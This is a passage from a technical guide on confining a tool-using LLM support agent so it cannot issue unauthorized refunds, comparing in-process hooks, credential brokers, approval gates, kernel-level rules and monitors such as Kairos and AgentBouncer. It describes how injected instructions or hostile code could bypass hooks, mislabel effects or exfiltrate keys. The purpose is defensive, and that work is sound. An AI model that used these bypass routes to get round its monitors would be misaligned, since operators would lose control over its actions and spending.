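| A calculator that evaluates the model's formula as Python | Yes | Write a parser that accepts only numbers, parentheses and the four arithmetic operators |
| A tool that loads files in pickle, Python's own storage format | It can, because loading such a file can run code | Accept JSON instead |
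| A tool that writes files anywhere | Possibly later, if it writes where Python looks for modules | Restrict it to a folder from which the program never imports |
| A shell command | No, but it may be able to change the hook's files before the next restart | Run it under an account that can't write to them |

The calculator shows how confinement can work inside one process. To refund half of a $180 lamp, the model only needs to submit `180 * 0.5`. A parser that accepts only numbers and four operators rejects everything else before any of it runs, so it meets the same condition as software fault isolation. It succeeds where `rexec` failed because it accepts such a small language.

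The row on writing files is easy to overlook, but as Dower notes, placing a file ahead of the intended module on Python's search path changes which code an application runs. Developers often do this by accident when they give a script the same name as a standard module.

Installed packages are a risk even if no tool runs model-written code, because a compromised package runs as soon as the program imports it. The shop can reduce this risk by using fewer packages, pinning their versions and reviewing updates, but a hook in the same process can't contain a package that is already compromised.

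### What Agenra's proofs cover

Verification might seem to be another way to make an in-process hook trustworthy. Agenra goes further in this direction than most designs. Its decisions come from a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs about the code. If the shop used Agenra, a refund would pass through these steps:

| Step | Do the proofs cover it? | What the shop still has to trust |
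|---|---|---|
| Python translates the shop's policy for the core | No | That the translation keeps the meaning |
| Python sends the core the proposed refund | No | That these are the arguments the tool will receive |
| The core checks the refund and deducts it from a quota | Yes, for selected properties | Lean's compiler and runtime, and some basic functions |
| Python runs `issue_refund` | No | That Python runs it only after an "allow", with the checked arguments |
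| The tool contacts the payment company | No | That the tool does only what the shop declared |

The proofs are strong for the step they cover. They establish, for example, that the core never exceeds a permission's quota and that it uses up a one-time approval before the tool runs, so a retry after a failure can't reuse it. The core runs in its own process, but Python still runs the tools, so hostile Python code in the agent's process could make a payment without consulting the core.

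Shivakumar and colleagues also require the framework to act on a refusal. They note that the guarantee would break if the framework logged a callback's exception and ran the tool anyway. LangChain's callbacks work this way by default, so the tool could still run after a refusal that was proved correct.

The proofs also can't make up for a rule the policy's author forgot. In one test, an agent had to send the public part of a confidential report to a particular person. The original policy required the message to be public but not to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls captured from live runs, Agenra allowed five messages with the wrong content. A guard they had written by hand for this task refused all five, and so did Agenra after they added the missing rule.

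The hand-written guard did equally well against attacks on that task. Without a guard, one model sent the confidential report in 15 of 20 attacked runs and another in 1 of 20. With either guard, neither model sent it. Checking calls in code therefore helped in these tests, but the proofs added no further protection.

The proofs are more useful when a policy changes. Suppose the shop gives the agent two permissions, the first for one refund on a customer's chair and the second for one refund on the same customer's lamp. A manager then widens the first permission to cover either item. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so a refund for the lamp now uses up the widened one, and a later refund for the chair fails. The change also lets the agent refund the lamp twice. Each refund still passes when tested alone, so simple tests would miss both problems.

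Agenra can certify that a policy change keeps every previously permitted sequence of calls working. Of 51 changes the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the 30 that didn't. A certificate does not mean that the new policy is safe. For example, raising a limit from one message to two breaks no existing sequence, so Agenra certifies it, but the agent can now send a second message.

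The added time is small. Tasks of three to five calls took a median of 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds with the Lean core, depending on the application, and 0.8 to 1.5 milliseconds with a Python equivalent.

### The trusted computing base of a 50-line hook

Suppose the shop's hook is 50 lines long. The figures below are rough estimates because the actual numbers depend on the installed packages and versions.

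| Code in the agent's process | Approximate lines |
|---|---|
| The hook | 50 |
| `decide`, the policy loader and the database code | Several hundred |
| LangChain, LangGraph and the packages they load | 100,000 or more |
| The Python interpreter and the parts of its standard library in use | Several hundred thousand |

The total is probably between half a million and a million lines, so the hook accounts for about one line in every 10,000 to 20,000. The operating system comes on top of that. To get a figure for the Python part, the shop can run this in the agent's process after start-up:

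```python
import sys
from pathlib import Path

files = {getattr(m, "__file__", None) for m in list(sys.modules.values())}
print(sum(len(Path(f).read_bytes().splitlines())
          for f in files if f and f.endswith(".py")))
```

The count leaves out compiled code, including the interpreter, and any module that the agent loads later.

By comparison, Erlingsson and Schneider's x86 prototype had a trusted computing base of about 5,150 lines of code, plus its assumptions about the compiler. The base was much smaller because it excluded the program under control, which could be any size and could be hostile. In an ordinary Python process, the trusted computing base includes that program.

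How much this matters depends on what else runs in the process. If the agent has only its three original tools, the shop's main concern is mistakes in the large base. Most of those would not affect refunds, so the shop can focus its tests on the few thousand lines between the model's reply and the payment. If `run_python` runs in the process, the base also includes every program the model might write, which nobody can review in advance.

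## Moving the decision, the credentials or the effect out of the process

If `run_python` runs in the agent's process, an injected instruction can lead the agent to run code that replaces the hook, changes its limits or calls `pay` directly. The shop can limit the damage by moving first the refund decision, then the payment key, and finally the tools into other processes, whose memory the operating system keeps separate.

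### A remote decision service

Moving `decide` is the smallest change. The hook sends the tool's name, its arguments and the customer's identity to a service on another machine. That service holds the limits and the day's total and returns "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person". Code in the agent's process can no longer raise the $200 limit or reset the total, and all the shop's agents share one policy.

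However, the agent's process still carries out the decision and holds the payment key. Hostile code can call `pay("A-1041", 900)` without contacting the service, or ask the service about $150 and then pay $900. If a developer forgot to put a hook on the older function for cancelled orders, that function never contacts the service either. In all these cases, the shop loses money even though the policy is intact.

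### A broker that holds the payment key

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that authorizes agents' tool calls, and lists three remedies for tools that bypass it, from weakest to strongest:

1. A program scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if the agent also has built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with the gateway.
2. The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files.
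3. The gateway becomes a credential broker, the only component that holds the secrets. The agent refers to each secret by a placeholder, and the broker fills in the real value only after it has authorized the call.

The shop's broker could be a small service that offers one operation, a refund:

1. `issue_refund` sends the broker the order number, the amount, the refund's idempotency key and a token from the login system that identifies the customer.
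2. The broker verifies the token, confirms that the order belongs to that customer, and applies both refund limits.
3. If the refund is allowed, the broker adds the payment key and sends the request to the payment company.
4. The broker returns the result to the tool without the key.

The same process now checks the amount and pays it, so nothing in the agent can change the amount in between. A missed hook also no longer results in an unchecked refund. If the function for cancelled orders contacts the payment company directly, the company rejects the request because the function has no key, and the developer discovers the problem when the feature stops working.

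This protection fails if a copy of the key remains somewhere the agent can read. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, workspace files and configuration files that any user could read. The shop should therefore issue a new payment key to the broker and cancel the old one. The broker should run under a different account or, preferably, on a different machine. The nightly script and the staff page should also use the broker.

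A broker that adds the key to requests also has to apply the refund rule itself. In *Caging the Agents*, the proxy that holds the keys limits the rate, destination and size of requests, but a single $900 refund could satisfy all three limits. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar gap in OAuth 2.1, a standard for access tokens. OAuth confirms that an agent's token is valid and has the right scope, but an attacker can still induce the agent to use it on the wrong target. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that restricts the agent to narrowly defined requests and never gives it the secret. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

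Hostile code can still request refunds from the broker that the rule permits, such as $150 refunds for customers whose login tokens are in the agent's memory. The broker limits the loss to $1,000 a day but can't distinguish these requests from genuine ones. It also protects only refunds, so protecting emails would require a broker that holds the mail service's credential.

### SoundGate

A gate outside the process can also control when an effect happens. Khan built SoundGate, a separate program written in Rust, after finding that agent frameworks let some actions run during an approval pause. A 22-line Python wrapper in the agent submits each effect to the gate and performs it only if the gate returns "release".

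A submission identifies the run and the effect, and states whether the effect needs approval. The gate checks it in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The $900 refund reaches the fourth check, so the gate holds it. Look-ups and other work continue, because the hold applies only to the refund. If the manager approves, the gate releases the refund. If LangGraph later reruns the same code, the second submission fails the duplicate check.

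If the manager rejects the refund, the gate refuses any new submission of the same refund in that run, and a later approval does not release it. If staff cancel the run instead, the gate drops the held refund and refuses anything a leftover thread submits.

Each approval or rejection carries a code computed from a secret, so a program without the secret can't forge one. The shop must keep this secret out of the agent's process. If the gate is unreachable, the wrapper refuses the effect. A hold has no time limit, but the shop can add a timer that rejects the refund after a deadline.

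Deduplication can leave a refund unpaid. If the agent's process crashes after the gate releases the refund but before the payment company receives it, the gate will refuse the next attempt as a duplicate. The customer gets nothing until someone compares the gate's log with the company's records. Retries after a network timeout should therefore happen inside the released effect, without a new submission to the gate. These retries still need the payment company's idempotency key. So does a refund that the model requests again in another run, because the gate treats it as a new effect.

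When Khan repeated the live-model experiment with SoundGate, the number of runs in which sensitive actions went ahead during the pause fell from 215 of 1,200 to none. With instructions injected into a support ticket, it fell from 121 of 400 to none.

The gate relies on the wrapper's label for whether a refund needs approval and doesn't check the amount, so hostile code could submit the $900 refund as one that needs no approval. Khan excludes dishonest submissions from SoundGate's guarantees. The shop would still need a broker that applies the $200 limit.

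### Kernel rules that leave only one route

The wrapper works only on tools that developers remember to wrap. To remove this dependence, Khan runs the tools where the Linux kernel allows network connections only to the gate, and describes two ways to do this:

- **An isolated network.** The tool process and the gate share a network that has no outside connection. If an unwrapped tool tries to contact the payment company, it gets a "network is unreachable" error.
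- **A filter on each connection.** Small programs loaded into the kernel, written for a system called eBPF, check every attempt by a chosen group of processes to connect or send data. They allow only the gate's address. This method leaves the rest of the machine's network unchanged, and Khan recommends it where the kernel supports it.

With either method, a forgotten wrapper causes an error instead of an unchecked payment. Mediation no longer depends on the agent's code, which satisfies Anderson's second requirement. Khan ran the repaired versions of five Python frameworks inside the isolated network, and all passed their tests.

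Those tests used no external services. In the shop, the tool process can no longer reach the payment company, so a released refund would need another route. The shop can place the payment broker behind the gate to send the money. The agent's main loop also needs to reach the model provider, so it should run separately from the confined tools.

The network rules don't stop a tool from writing a file that another program acts on, or from passing a message to a local process through a socket or shared memory. Khan tested one example of each of these three channels, and all of them worked when nothing confined the tool. A profile for seccomp, the kernel's filter for system calls, blocked all three. Landlock, another kernel feature, can limit writes to one working folder. The shop should add these restrictions if, for example, the nightly script reads refund requests from a shared folder. Neither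 restriction protects against a flaw in the kernel itself.

### What Khan verified, and what the gate costs

Khan proved SoundGate's four main properties for a mathematical model of its admission logic: it holds effects until someone decides on them, never releases a rejected effect, never releases the same effect twice in a run, and refuses effects from cancelled runs. One of the proofs covers any number of runs and effects.

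The proofs do not cover the whole running program. To check the program against the model, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both, and the results never differed. A separate tool checked the real code under every possible ordering of two competing threads in three small scenarios. These checks exposed two bugs, one of which could release the same effect twice. The guarantee still depends on the Rust compiler, the operating system and the shop's own wrappers.

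Khan measured the gate's delay on τ-bench's retail tasks. The gate released all 20 legitimate changes in 20 conversations. Submission and immediate approval added a median of 1.1 milliseconds, while each conversation took more than half a minute with or without the gate.

The delay is longer if the gate's decisions must survive a crash, because the gate then writes each one to disk before responding. A single client waited about 10 milliseconds per effect and completed 124 effects a second. With 128 clients, the gate combined many decisions into each disk write and handled about 12,000 effects a second. The shop should use this mode, because a gate that lost its record of released refunds could release them again.

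### Checks on system calls and outgoing requests

SoundGate receives the effects that tools declare. Three other systems check what programs actually do when they make system calls or send data out of their environment.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses eBPF to enforce rules inside the Linux kernel. A rule might forbid an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since its last edit. ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and connections and passes them on when data moves, so the rule still applies if the agent hides the commit inside a script.

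The evaluation used 38 rules from real software projects, with five recorded work sessions per rule. Of the 190 sessions, 76 followed the rule and 114 broke it through a direct tool call, a script or a harmless-looking file. An agent continued from each recording, and a language model judged whether the agent ended up complying.

| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly stopped, of 76 | Correct outcomes |
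|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

The difference between 45.3% and 75.8% reflects two advantages of ActPlane. It detected 77.2% of violations, while the tool-level systems in the study detected 34% to 40% and missed almost all the hidden ones. It also tells the agent which rule it broke and how to comply. Without these explanations, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations, but the agent complied after only 31.4% of them. For a refund limit, detection matters more than whether the agent later complies.

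ActPlane slowed recorded agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules, and it slowed Linux kernel compilation by up to 8.4%. One of its responses, `kill`, stops a program only after the forbidden operation, which is too late for a payment. The shop would need `block`, which acts before the operation.

ActPlane can also miss effects inside another service. On 361 safety tasks, it prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. Some of the remaining 28 were uploads or database changes inside a service that its kernel checks did not cover. A refund is similar, because the money moves on the payment company's systems.

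*AgentBouncer* uses a language model for the difficult decisions. The kernel pauses each relevant system call and passes it to a separate process. Stored earlier decisions and a list of 60 permitted patterns settle almost all of these requests. In runs without an attack, an average of only 7.8 of about 28,000 requests reached the model, which assessed whether each was safe and necessary for the task.

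In one test, a tool called `validate_patch` did its advertised job but also tried to delete a system password file. The call's name and arguments looked harmless, so checking them could not catch the deletion. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run. Across 340 attacks, it reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. With a system that applied fixed rules to tool calls, 28.82% of the attacks succeeded. In runs without an attack, that system made about a quarter of legitimate calls fail, compared with 0.25% for AgentBouncer.

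AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to an average coding task. That overhead may be acceptable for coding, but a model's judgment is a poor substitute for an exact comparison with $200. The model also receives the user's task and the agent's explanation of the call, so injected text can influence it.

*Kairos* puts the whole agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can affect anything outside it only through files, network traffic and the terminal, and all three pass through a monitor on the host. The monitor can allow an effect, refuse it or hold it while the agent continues. For example, a malicious setup guide may tell a coding agent to install a script that runs at every commit. Kairos holds the new file in a temporary copy of the folder. When the agent commits and the script tries to send out a private key, the monitor refuses the request and discards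 the script.

Kairos guarantees that no effect leaves without passing the monitor, even if the agent is entirely hostile. This guarantee holds if there are no other channels, the model provider does not help the attacker, and the host and monitor work correctly. The guarantee does not ensure that the monitor makes the right decision. A written policy decides whether to allow most effects, and a separate language model or a person decides the rest.

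On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without it. When the monitor refused every uncertain effect instead of holding it, the agent completed only 42.7%. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so an adapter gave the monitor named tool calls. The results therefore measure the monitor's decisions, not how well it recognizes actions from real files and network requests. In separate measurements of the real boundary, Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per network request.

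If the shop used Kairos, it should have the monitor decide each refund before the agent continues. By default, Kairos can hold a request that changes something and give the agent a stand-in reply, which the agent could mistake for confirmation that the refund went through.

### The ARM proxy and Anderson's requirements

A check on tool calls can also run outside the agent. *Causality Laundering* presents ARM, a proxy between an agent and its tool servers, and claims that it meets all three of Anderson's requirements:

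| Requirement | Basis for the claim | What the shop must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | ARM is the only proxy between the agent and the tools | Tool servers accept calls only from ARM |
| Tamper-proof | ARM runs in a separate process from the language model | ARM is also separate from the agent's code and from any tool that runs code |
| Small enough to verify | About 910 lines apply fixed rules in four layers | The shop also trusts Python, ARM's libraries and the operating system |

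The paper acknowledges that the first claim depends on correct deployment, because code alone can't guarantee that every call goes through the proxy. If the agent's process also holds the payment key, it can make a payment directly and bypass ARM. Moving the key to the refund tool's server and closing other network routes would make it much more likely that every call goes through the proxy.

Developers can also use ARM without the proxy by calling its `evaluate()` function before each tool runs. This applies the same rules, but as an ordinary in-process hook. Running the check in a separate process keeps the agent framework and its many packages out of the trusted computing base, which matters more than the 910-line count.

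ARM's rules took less than a millisecond in each of three constructed attack scenarios. One rule refuses the tool call that immediately follows a refusal, in case that call reveals something the agent learned from being refused. In the shop, ARM could therefore refuse a $900 refund and then block a legitimate email explaining the decision to the customer.

### Dividing the refund rule between layers

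Checks outside the process are harder to bypass, but they have less information about what an action means. A system call that opens a connection shows an address and a port but not, for example, the amount of a refund, so AgentBouncer and Kairos also use a network proxy that decrypts requests.

The proxy can read the amount after decrypting the request, but the request may identify a payment instead of order A-1041. It also might not show who is signed in, whether that person is a customer or a manager, or whether anyone approved the refund. *Kairos* acknowledges that a policy at its boundary can express only some of the rules that a policy on tool calls can. The shop could give the proxy information about orders, customers and approvals, but the proxy would then be a payment broker.

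It makes more sense to divide the rule according to what each layer can reliably check:

| Part of the rule | In the agent's hook | Outside the agent's process |
|---|---|---|
| Only known tools may run | Refuse unknown tools | Give no credentials to unknown tools |
| The order belongs to the customer | Check early and explain a refusal | Broker checks the login token and order records |
| $200 limit | Start the approval process for larger refunds | Broker checks the final amount |
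| $1,000 daily limit | Optional early check that reserves nothing | Broker checks the total and reserves the amount in one step |
| Manager's approval | Pause the run and show the exact refund | Broker checks the stored approval and uses it once |
| No duplicate payment | Pass on the same refund key | Broker and payment company recognize repeats |
| No other route to a refund | None | Only the broker has the key, and kernel rules block other connections |

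The hook is still useful because it can explain a refusal to the model and pause the conversation for a manager. If the hook fails, the customer may get a confusing error, but the broker still enforces the limits.

### The delay over 40 tool calls

Suppose a long support task makes 40 tool calls in sequence and checks each one once. APort's median time for its remote service is 53 milliseconds, excluding network time.

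| Check | Delay per call | Delay for 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Local gate | 1 ms | 0.04 seconds |
| Local gate that first writes to disk | 10 ms | 0.4 seconds |
| Remote decision service | 53 ms | 2.1 seconds |

Zheng and colleagues report that a single model reply takes 2 to 10 seconds, so 40 replies would take 80 to 400 seconds. Even the remote service would add less than 3% to that time. If only two of the 40 calls are refunds and the rest need no remote check, the service would add about a tenth of a second in total.
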